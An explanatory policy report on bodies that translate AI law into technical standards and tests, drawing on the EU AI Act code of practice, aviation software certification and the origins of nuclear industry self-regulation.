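# Intermediaries between governments and frontier AI developers, and their precedents in nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity

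## What an intermediary between government and AI developers does

Laws on artificial intelligence mostly set general goals, such as requiring a system to be safe, secure, accurate and open to human oversight. Someone then has to work out what those goals mean for a particular model and a particular test. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, largely do this themselves, but standards committees, industry associations, private auditors or public testing institutes could do it instead. This report uses "translation body", which is not a legal term, for any organisation that turns a policy requirement into technical standards or tests that a developer can meet and others can check. Nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity all have such bodies, and proposals for AI borrow from all three.

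### From a statute to a verdict

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk" must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model has systemic risk, roughly, if it is about as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm on a large scale. *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, repeats the phrase about cybersecurity and adds that the duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product. The main worry is theft of the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them can run the model. A security engineer cannot tell from the word "adequate" whether a given data centre complies.

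The European Parliament and the member states wrote that duty, and a group of independent experts then drafted a procedure for deciding what counts as "adequate". The European Commission released their work, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. A developer that signs the code first writes down a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences must stop. The goal has to cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no existing access to the target. Stopping these attackers is now the minimum for "adequate" security. A foreign intelligence service is far more capable, and a developer must defend against one only if the developer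 counts it among the "other expected threat actors".

A technician cannot implement an attacker profile directly, so the drafters listed objectives in an appendix, with measures for each. Under these measures, the developer keeps a registry of every device and location that holds a copy of the parameters. It encrypts stored copies with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to resist tampering. It authorises each person and program that can reach the parameters, and reviews these authorisations at least every six months. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective, provided it justifies the change.

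Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, call this finer layer a technical specification. It prescribes detailed technical requirements, whereas a standard gives guidance on rules and processes. (Ziosi was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the code.) A shipping container needs only one document, because the dimensions and performance requirements are enough to build and test it. Roberts and Ziosi argue that a standard for advanced AI needs specifications beneath it, because formal standards bodies work too slowly to give detailed guidance on how to test a new model.

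Someone then has to test the defences. Samwald and colleagues listed frequent red-teaming, in which people attack the system as an adversary would, along with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and periodic tests of staff integrity. Independent external security reviews are for cases where internal expertise is inadequate, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

The developer may release the model only if it has itself determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It records its Security Goal, measures and reasoning in a Model Report, which it normally sends by the time of release to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The AI Office then assesses whether the developer has complied. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce compliance, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code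 of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among its powers.

The drafters pushed the translation furthest on security. On the larger question of how much risk from a model is acceptable, Samwald and colleagues let each developer set its own standard. Each signatory defines tiers of risk in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer also adds a safety margin and explains why the result is acceptable. The AI Office can find the explanation weak, but it has no figure to judge it by comparable to the ten attackers and the million euros used for security.

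### Four jobs

The work people call "standards" or "auditing" involves at least four jobs, and an organisation that is good at one may be very bad at another. People often talk as if one organisation would do them all.

The code's drafters wrote the standard. Writing a standard requires technical knowledge and some claim to represent more than one interest, but no access to any developer's systems.

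Interpreting the code starts after it is written and never quite ends. For example, the code's "frequent" red-teaming could mean every week or every year. Developers interpret such terms first, when they write their own procedures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page records that the signatories also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to make application of the code coherent. Because a loose interpretation by the taskforce could undo strict wording, its work is worth following for anyone who wants to know what the code requires in practice.

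Checking whether a developer meets the standard takes a different set of resources, including outside evaluators, access to the model and time. The code's default is for qualified external evaluators to test what a model can do alongside the developer's own team. They must have expertise in the risk being tested, handle information securely and agree to protect trade secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time (for example, 20 business days for most risks). A developer may do without external evaluators if the model is similar to, or no more dangerous than, one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. If it finds none, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

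Intermediaries also report back to government, both on particular developers and on the rules themselves. Under the code, external evaluators' available reports go into the Model Report, and evaluators can send details of the access they had directly to the AI Office. An evaluator who has run the same test on several models also knows which clauses are ambiguous and which measurements are worthless. If the regulator never learns this, it will keep enforcing those clauses and requiring those measurements.

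*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an earlier and influential scheme that divided the work a little differently, into three building blocks: processes for setting standards, registration and reporting that let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. The scheme does not list interpretation separately, though interpretation has turned out to be a good part of the work in the European case.

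### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

Political scientists had a general account of such arrangements before frontier AI became a subject of law. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party, the intermediary (I), to the usual textbook account of regulation, in which a regulator (R) makes a rule and a target (T) must follow it. In the resulting R–I–T model, an intermediary is any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. It can be a company, a charity, a public agency or even a state. The arrangement can be a formal contract or a tacit one, as when a regulator makes companies publish figures, expecting campaigners to read them.

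A regulator uses an intermediary to supply assets the regulator lacks. Abbott and colleagues sort these assets into four kinds. Operational capacity means staff, services and access to the target, which is the organisation being regulated. Expertise means knowing how the target's business works and how the rule applies to it. Independence, from the target or the regulator, makes a finding credible. Legitimacy is the readiness of others to accept the result. The same organisation may have an asset in one setting and lack it in another, and the assets can conflict. For example, an auditor may be formally independent but still depend on the target for its fees. This tension is sharp in frontier AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies.

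Abbott and colleagues also hypothesise that regulators will rely most on intermediaries to interpret rules that are broad or ambiguous, or that apply to very different targets. The AI Act's rules meet both conditions.

Intermediaries can also form chains. *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which engages private auditors to monitor food imports and empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors, or formally recognise them as competent to do the checks. Each extra link adds capacity, but it also adds an organisation whose competence and motives someone has to monitor. Information also travels back along the chain, and this can improve a rule after its adoption or allow the parties it regulates to change it in their favour.

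The model helps to distinguish intermediaries from three related kinds of actor, including regulators. A regulator can make binding rules and punish breaches on its own authority, while an intermediary depends on the regulator or the market for any power it has. The distinction is not sharp, because a body with wide latitude to interpret a vague rule is in effect making one, and Abbott and colleagues accept that some intermediaries become secondary regulators in this way.

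A lobby group, by contrast, carries the target's wishes to the regulator and has no role in applying the rule. Here too, one organisation can be both intermediary and lobbyist. An industry association that drafts safety guidance may well also lobby against a bill.

Consultants are the hardest to distinguish from intermediaries, because the same firm, with the same staff, may do both consulting and auditing, and the developer may pay for both. The difference is who relies on the result. A consultant's advice is for the client, who can ignore it. A firm acts as an intermediary when a regulator, a court or the public relies on its findings, regardless of who paid for them.

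### How a private text gains legal force

A document that a committee or company writes does not bind anyone else on its own. There are several ways to give it force, and they differ in practice in what happens to a developer that ignores it.

Incorporation by reference gives an outside standard the strongest legal force. A legislature or agency cites the standard in a law or regulation, which makes it part of the legal duty. A company that departs from it breaks the law even if its own method is better. Roberts and Ziosi say the practice is widespread because it saves regulators from writing complex specifications themselves.

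Presumption of conformity gives companies more freedom in how they comply. A company that meets the named standard is presumed to comply with the law until someone shows otherwise, while one that doesn't must prove its compliance by other means. In the EU, this presumption applies to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write for this purpose. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, companies can rely on codes of practice to show compliance only until such a standard exists.

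The code itself therefore has the weaker status of endorsed guidance. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty. Samwald and colleagues added that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, but the Act still applies to its models.

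A statute can give a company that met a standard, or that holds a certificate from an approved body, a defence or partial protection from liability when someone sues it for harm. Courts apply this protection, so no inspector has to enforce the standard. The company's incentive to comply depends on how much it fears being sued. If the standard is bad, the injured person bears the consequences by losing some of the claim.

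A customer, insurer or investor can make a standard binding without a statute by writing it into a contract. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can force their suppliers to get certified this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for general-purpose models, whose buyers come from every sector and seldom have that much leverage over the few companies that sell them.

### Why developers' own documents fill the gap

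All of these routes depend on having a text worth giving force to, and in AI there is often no such text. The European standards organisations, for example, missed their August 2025 deadline for standards on the AI Act's high-risk systems. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, a June 2026 analysis, offers a reason that goes beyond any one delay, which is that two professions write the rules for AI and few people know both fields well. People trained in computer science and engineering think about how systems fail, which tests are effective and how to measure risk before release. Lawyers think about who is responsible, what process a person is owed and how that person can challenge a decision. The questions that regulation has struggled most to specify fall between the two fields.

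Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements conflict if the system that does best on Article 15 is one that nobody can effectively oversee. The drafters left that conflict to standards that do not yet exist. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, left a legal question open instead. It had detailed provisions on testing for dangerous capabilities but none on how a test result affects who is liable.

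A provider that has to ship its product decides what "adequate" will mean, writes that down and certifies its system against it. If harm follows, a court or regulator looks for a benchmark, and the provider's document may be the only one available. Just Security argues that providers therefore end up setting the standards that others use to judge them.

US employment law provides the best evidence for the argument, because federal agencies once succeeded in translating one of its requirements into a measurable test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it does not define a disparity or a fair test. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 supplied the numbers for the aptitude tests of the day. Under their four-fifths rule, a selection rate for one group below 80 per cent of the rate for the most favoured group may indicate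 discrimination. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men who apply and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 35/50, or 70 per cent, which is below the threshold. Nobody has produced an equivalent that fits machine-learning hiring tools, so the companies that run these tools are writing their own.

That success also shows that choosing such a threshold is always partly a policy decision. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom under the country's equality law.

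Other cases in the analysis are less persuasive. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm that wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud, and Just Security argues that no published error standard existed to force a correction. That is true, but an agency determined to find fraud might have ignored a standard too. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died in 2025, is more relevant. Its drafters left the definition of "high-impact" systems and most of the obligations to later regulations, and critics objected that they could not judge the act because its real content had not been written.

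The vocabulary gap cannot be the whole explanation, and Just Security does not claim that it is. Standards bodies are short of money for the task, and industry members of working groups have reason to keep specifications loose. The European code came close to the joint drafting by technical and legal staff that Just Security recommends, since its chairs included Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. This mixed group produced a threshold for security that an outsider can apply, but not one for acceptable risk. A likelier reason than vocabulary is that nobody yet knows how to measure that risk, or that nobody could agree on a limit.

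Just Security proposes judging any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to assess a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The code's minimum attacker meets this criterion, but the risk tiers mostly do not. The code's glossary also partly fails, because it defines "best practice" as whatever providers of such models accept as best among themselves.

### The bodies and the disagreement

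A fairly small set of organisations does this work for frontier AI, or is in line to do it.

| Body | Where | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | EU | Part of the European Commission; receives Model Reports and assesses compliance |
| CEN and CENELEC | EU | Standards organisations that write the harmonised standards for the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | International | Joint committee on AI standards, with 45 participating countries |
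| Frontier Model Forum | Industry | Consortium of frontier developers; publishes guidance and technical reports |
| MLCommons | Industry | Engineering consortium; publishes performance and safety benchmarks |
| Independent verification organizations | California | Outside bodies that the state designates to assess AI systems |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US | Federal centre for AI testing and standards |
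| AI Security Institute | UK | Government institute that evaluates advanced models |

There are five competing views on who should have the decisive role. Some people would give it to expert committees whose standards the law then cites. Others prefer a body that the industry owns and pays for, because they think only developers know the systems well enough. Supporters of the Californian approach want private verifiers licensed by the state. Advocates of a public technical institute want government to build the expertise and run the tests itself. Opponents of all four approaches argue that public authorities should decide what risk is acceptable, and that legislators should not hand those decisions over.

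The disagreement is about four questions. Can an outside body learn enough about a system that its developer knows far better? Does such a body eventually come to serve the companies it checks? Who is accountable when the body is wrong? Can any standard stay current when models change faster than committees meet?

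## The case for expert committees that write standards the law refers to

Supporters of expert committees want legislators to set the goal, engineers to write a standard for meeting it, and a public authority to decide whether to accept that standard. Legislators then don't need to know how to test flight software or a language model. The engineers come from manufacturers, suppliers, customers, test laboratories and often the regulator, and they have to agree on one text, so no company can write its own rules alone. The authority can refuse the text, accept part of it or add conditions.

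O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung made this case for advanced AI while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, arguing mostly from how standard-setting already works. In the United States, privately written standards are one of the main sources of compulsory safety measures, and federal law directs agencies to prefer them to standards they write themselves. Safety specialists at different companies first converge informally on good practice. A standards organisation then turns some of it into a precise text, under rules on open participation, balance and appeals. Legislators or agencies cite the text, and international bodies such as ISO try to align it with what other countries use. A committee can usually revise a standard faster than a government can revise a regulation, and a text that rival companies have already accepted is at least politically feasible. US law also gives genuine standard-setting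 special antitrust protection, so competitors can work together on safety this way with less legal risk.

O'Keefe and colleagues did not claim that this is the best way to regulate technology, and they listed drawbacks including heavy industry representation, weak democratic accountability, the price of the texts and a built-in bias toward uniformity over experiment. In the comments, a reader who had written an earlier report on AI standards added that standards spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else but, the reader argued, have trouble influencing the leaders. That is a serious problem for frontier AI, because the leaders are the law's main concern. The best reply is that in aviation the most advanced manufacturers do work to committee standards.

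### From "extremely improbable" to one in a billion

The US rule on the systems of large passenger aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids designs in which a single failure could cause one. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants, such as a total loss of electrical power, whatever faults led to it. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

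"Extremely improbable" in aviation rules is about as vague as "adequate" in the AI Act, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplies a figure in an advisory circular, a guidance document without the force of law. The circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts the limit at roughly one in a billion per flight hour.

British regulators worked out that figure from their rules for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. All the systems together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. To check that total directly, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which the regulators thought impractical. They assumed instead that an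 aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions of this kind, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours before they retire, a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.1 times, on average, in the life of the fleet. This fits the FAA's definition in words, which is a failure that nobody expects to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the type.

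The inputs to the original derivation are all round numbers, and accounts of them differ. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a record of about four system-related accidents per ten million hours, and says the objective was set at one per ten million because a safety objective should improve on the record. On that account, the figure is partly an aspiration. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft designed with them and the accompanying engineering principles have proved acceptably safe in service. This service record now supports the figure better than the original derivation does.

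Milder failures have looser limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the guidance | Limit per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

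The FAA treats calculated failure probabilities as an aid to engineering judgement. It can reject a design even if the calculated probability is below 10⁻⁹, when experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### From the aircraft to its software

The circular refers engineers to methods in two documents from SAE International, an engineering society. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers safety assessment. The FAA recognises these methods as valid when engineers apply them correctly, but lets manufacturers use others.

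Suppose a computer moves a control surface on an aircraft's tail, and a wrong command could cause a crash. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what could go wrong with each function and how bad it would be. They classify the wrong command as catastrophic, so its limit is 10⁻⁹. They then draw a fault tree, working backwards from the wrong command to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. If two channels would both have to fail in the same hour, and each has a 3 × 10⁻⁵ probability of doing so, the combined probability is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, just inside the limit. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers also look for shared causes, such as a fire, leaking fluid or the same maintenance error in both channels.

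This calculation does not work for software. If both channels run the same program, a mistake in it can affect both at once. The program will also go wrong every time it meets the conditions that expose the mistake, whereas wear in a part causes failures at random. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by four people from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the equipment maker Rockwell Collins, explains that the usual statistical methods of quality assurance work well for physical devices but do not apply to software. A manufacturer also cannot run the program long enough to demonstrate the figure, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

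Engineers therefore assign aviation software a level based on the severity of the failure it could contribute to, from Level A for catastrophic to Level D for minor, rather than a probability of failure. The developer then normally follows DO-178C, a document from RTCA, a US non-profit that writes aviation standards. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, development, verification, version control and quality assurance, and describes the evidence that satisfies each. The required care rises with the harm a failure could do, from 26 objectives at Level D to 71 at Level A. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. An inspector can tell from the evidence how carefully the developer worked, but not how often the software will fail.

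One objective, which applies only at Level A, shows how specific this evidence can be. The developer's tests must achieve "modified condition/decision coverage". A decision in a program often depends on several conditions, and the tests have to show that each of them can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, uses the example of a program that returns a cup of coffee only if there is a kettle, a cup and coffee. Three yes-or-no conditions give 2³ = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough:

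| Kettle | Cup | Coffee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Cup of coffee |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |

Each of the lower three rows differs from the top row in one condition, and the result changes each time. The four combinations left out each have at least two conditions unmet, so they add no information about any single condition. With ten such conditions, 11 tests can replace 1,024. NASA recommends the method in its software handbook when running every combination is impractical.

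*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. But grading by severity limits that cost to software that could contribute to a catastrophe.

The coverage test reveals logic that the other tests did not properly exercise, but it cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought to include. If the coffee program should also check for water but does not, the four tests above would still give full coverage. The scheme also depends on engineers judging severity correctly, and they misjudged it for a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX.

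### How the text became acceptable to regulators

RTCA wrote DO-178C with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. From 2005, a joint committee brought together aircraft manufacturers, equipment suppliers, tool makers and certification authorities. Smaller groups drafted the text, and the full committee settled it by consensus, working through objections instead of outvoting the people who raised them. RTCA's version is dated December 2011, and EUROCAE's equivalent, ED-12C, followed in January 2012. The committee also compiled a companion volume of frequently asked questions and discussion papers, so the people who wrote the standard kept much of the job of interpreting it.

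The text had no official standing until regulators accepted it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means, though not the only one, of complying with the airworthiness rules for software. A manufacturer that uses this means must follow it in all applicable respects. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts the same text. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lets a manufacturer use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. Aviation Today (2017) reported that EASA's document followed two years of work with the FAA and industry associations on both sides of the Atlantic, including a joint public consultation.

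In practice, most developers take the accepted route. Hayhurst and colleagues described the previous edition, DO-178B, as the primary means of getting FAA approval for airborne software. A voluntary standard can therefore matter almost as much as a compulsory one if the alternative is a long argument with the regulator.

The regulators also kept much of the control. The FAA can ask for any evidence it needs to confirm that a developer has met the objectives. It added its own guidance on software that operators load or modify after delivery. If it publishes its own rule for matching software levels to severity, that rule takes precedence over the one in DO-178C.

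British regulators, not the RTCA committee, chose the one-in-a-billion figure, and the FAA adopted it. The committee's software engineers had to agree on what careful work looks like for a program that could cause a catastrophe, but they did not have to decide how many catastrophes are acceptable. This division of responsibility probably made agreement much easier, and it is the part of the aviation arrangement that people are most likely to overlook when they propose copying it for AI.

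### The European standards for AI

On paper, the EU has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The AI Act sets the requirements, and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act. If the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission submits the reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal, and publication there creates the presumption of conformity.

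The committees have been late throughout. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the August 2025 one. A new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Even if the committees had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

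Just Security notes that the Commission therefore proposed to postpone the duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force, with new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Here a late standard delayed the law itself, whereas in aviation the rule came first, and the FAA could enforce it using its own engineers' judgement while the committees worked.

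In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. National members and stakeholders still comment on each draft at the "enquiry" stage, but if the result is positive, the committee can publish without the final formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. This somewhat weakens the argument for committees, because much of a standard's authority comes from having answered the objections to it.

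The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a way for providers of high-risk systems to show that they meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The standard covers how a provider governs and documents its work and controls a system over its life. Smith's newsletter post on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, called it a home-grown European text and noted that it had overtaken a draft based on an international standard.

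The draft had gone out for comment on 30 October 2025. At that stage an online catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, listed publication for January 2027, so the standard arrived about six months ahead of that forecast. It may not have needed the shortcut, since a later entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026.

The rest of the set, which will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging among other things, is less advanced. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists publication for January 2027. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a security objective, which is very close to the question the Act leaves open for frontier models.

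However, none of these standards is for frontier models, which the code of practice covers. A developer could meet EN 18286 in full and still have no agreed method for testing whether its newest model can help someone build a weapon.

### The Appia Foundation

A management standard lacks the criteria an outside assessor needs to judge whether a particular model or product passes. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 17 June, intends to write them. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, and Appia belongs to its Joint Development Foundation, which gives companies a legal structure for writing specifications together. The reader who commented on O'Keefe and colleagues' essay had suggested the Joint Development Foundation as a possible home for an AI safety standards body.

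Appia has 13 initial members. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop large models. Arm, Ericsson, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens make chips, networks or industrial equipment, and Mastercard runs a payment network. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia helps companies comply with AI rules, and Armilla AI works on insuring AI risks. Anthropic, Meta and xAI are not among the initial members.

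The foundation plans two layers of specifications, one with requirements and guidance and the other with material for assessment, such as testing criteria. The specifications are meant to be modular. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model could reuse the developer's existing evidence about the model and have only its own part assessed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds a diplomatic aim, which is to give national institutions a shared technical language so that they can rely on one another's findings.

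Like RTCA, Appia brings competitors, suppliers and assessors together to write one text. Nemko Digital, part of one of the founding members, says that members write the specifications in working groups open to all of them, and warns that meeting a specification does not automatically mean complying with any law. Regulators sat on RTCA's committee, and the process ended with an advisory circular. But Appia's founding list includes no public authority, and nothing in the launch commits one to accept the results. Until a regulator accepts them, Appia is closer to an industry consortium than to a committee whose standards the law cites.

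### Settled matters and leading-edge ones

Roberts and Ziosi propose a way for formal standards bodies and newer organisations such as Appia to share the work. They deliberately interviewed a mix of people, including members of formal standards bodies, people at competing institutions such as business consortia, and users of standards in government and companies. People who write standards have an interest in writing more of them, and one interviewee said that to some of these people "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

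Their case study was fairness in large language models. Regulators and engineers had studied fairness in software for years before these models complicated it. If a program sorts job applicants, an engineer can count how many people from each group get an interview, and there are known corrections, such as rebalancing the data, changing the training or adjusting the results. A language model writes text for thousands of different tasks, so it is unclear what to count. Any bias in the model also passes into the products that other companies build on it, and the developer may change the model before anyone has finished measuring it.

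The existing standards help only a little with bias and fairness. One ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Another document sets out methods for treating unwanted bias, but not specifically for language models. Several interviewees doubted that committees accustomed to technical disagreements could settle a moral one. Others thought committees could still offer useful, more general guidance, provided they did not prescribe an ethical position.

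Interviewees also reported that few companies adopt international AI standards other than the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. An AI model works without shared standards, unlike computers communicating over the internet. The interviewees described several leading developers, including OpenAI, as largely absent from the committees. That description may be out of date, because OpenAI now lists the ISO/IEC committee on AI among the bodies in which it takes part, though membership alone doesn't show how much work it does there.

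Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should handle "trailing-edge" matters, where practice has largely settled, mainly through management and process standards. Newer partners, such as engineering consortia like MLCommons and the government institutes that evaluate models, would write "leading-edge" specifications, for example on how to test a new model. MLCommons already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee, but the institutes' ties to it appeared weak.

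Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first is that newer organisations could replace the formal bodies altogether, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. But internet companies needed common standards to make their own products work. A safety standard mainly protects other people, so companies have less reason to write a demanding one unless someone presses them. The second is for the formal bodies to work faster. Roberts and Ziosi fear this would weaken the consensus procedure and still leave the bodies slower than their rivals, and the European shortcut carries that risk.

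The evidence consists of insiders' opinions on a single case, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that it represents the whole field. Their division of labour makes sense on grounds of speed. For frontier models, however, the leading-edge specifications would largely determine what a word like "adequate" means, and the partners who would write them mostly lack the open and balanced procedure that justified citing committee standards in law.

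In aviation, by contrast, the joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE wrote separate supplements to DO-178C for techniques including object-oriented programming and formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check software). So a formal committee can write detailed specifications for newer methods. But those techniques had been in use elsewhere for decades, and AI developers will not wait that long for specifications.

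### Whether AI has a counterpart to one in a billion

No AI law or standard has an equivalent figure, partly because it would be hard to derive one. The British regulators derived the aviation figure by starting with a record of accidents per flight hour. Fortunately, there is no such record for the harms that worry legislators most, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a model's help. There is also no obvious unit to replace the flight hour, because a model might answer a billion questions harmlessly and then give one answer that contributes to a disaster.

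The regulators then divided the total among a hundred failure conditions. Engineers can list an aircraft's failure conditions because they designed each function for a purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model has no complete list of its abilities and may discover some only after release. Multiplying probabilities in a fault tree also requires that the parts fail independently. If a developer uses one copy of a model to check another, the two are likely to share flaws, like two aircraft channels running the same program.

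The aviation figure was also never meant to cover deliberate misuse, because the FAA's guidance excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events it covers. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about people who are trying to cause a disaster. The EU code's minimum attacker is probably the nearest thing AI has to a public threshold, but it describes how strong a developer's defences must be, not how often they may fail.

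Numerical limits are easier to set for narrower systems, as the four-fifths rule in US hiring shows. An agency that screens benefit claims for fraud could also measure its rate of false accusations, since it can count both the claims and the mistakes. However, no public authority has chosen a limit for that rate. Catastrophic harm from frontier models also has no chosen limit, and nobody knows how to measure it.

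Aviation also shows that a regulator can set safety requirements without calculating a probability of failure. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. The agency also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crew or maintenance staff. These cases, along with software, are a better precedent for AI than the one-in-a-billion figure. For instance, a committee could specify how a developer must store a model's parameters without knowing the probability of theft.

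The details of DO-178C would be hard to transfer to AI, though. Its method depends on written requirements that engineers can trace to particular pieces of code, but nobody writes a requirement for each parameter of a neural network, because training sets the parameters. The coverage test would also reveal very little about what a language model might do. The program that runs the model performs largely the same arithmetic on every prompt, so a few harmless questions could exercise nearly all of its code.

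A committee for frontier AI would therefore have to choose other kinds of evidence, such as records of training data, tests of dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat the safeguards. It would also need reason to think that developers who produce good evidence build safer models. Aviation regulators have decades of flights to support the equivalent belief. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a future AI standards body to state how far each standard, properly applied, would reduce the worst risks. Nobody can yet state this for EN 18286 or the specifications that Appia plans to write.

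## The case for a body that the industry owns

Supporters of an industry-owned body think the best judge of a dangerous operation is someone who runs one like it. An engineer from another company knows which records people tidy up before an inspection and which alarms they have learned to ignore. Staff may also tell that engineer things they would hide from an official who can fine them. And if a disaster at one company would ruin all the others, each has a reason to be strict with its peers. The companies pay for the body, so it can hire experienced people at industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot match.

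A body that the industry owns sends people into the plant to check it, whereas RTCA's committee wrote a text and left the checking to others. The main precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US electricity companies founded in 1979.

### From Three Mile Island to INPO

In March 1979 a valve stuck open on a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had also cut back the water, but they realised their mistake in time. The operators at Three Mile Island worked for a different company, and nobody had passed the lesson on to them.

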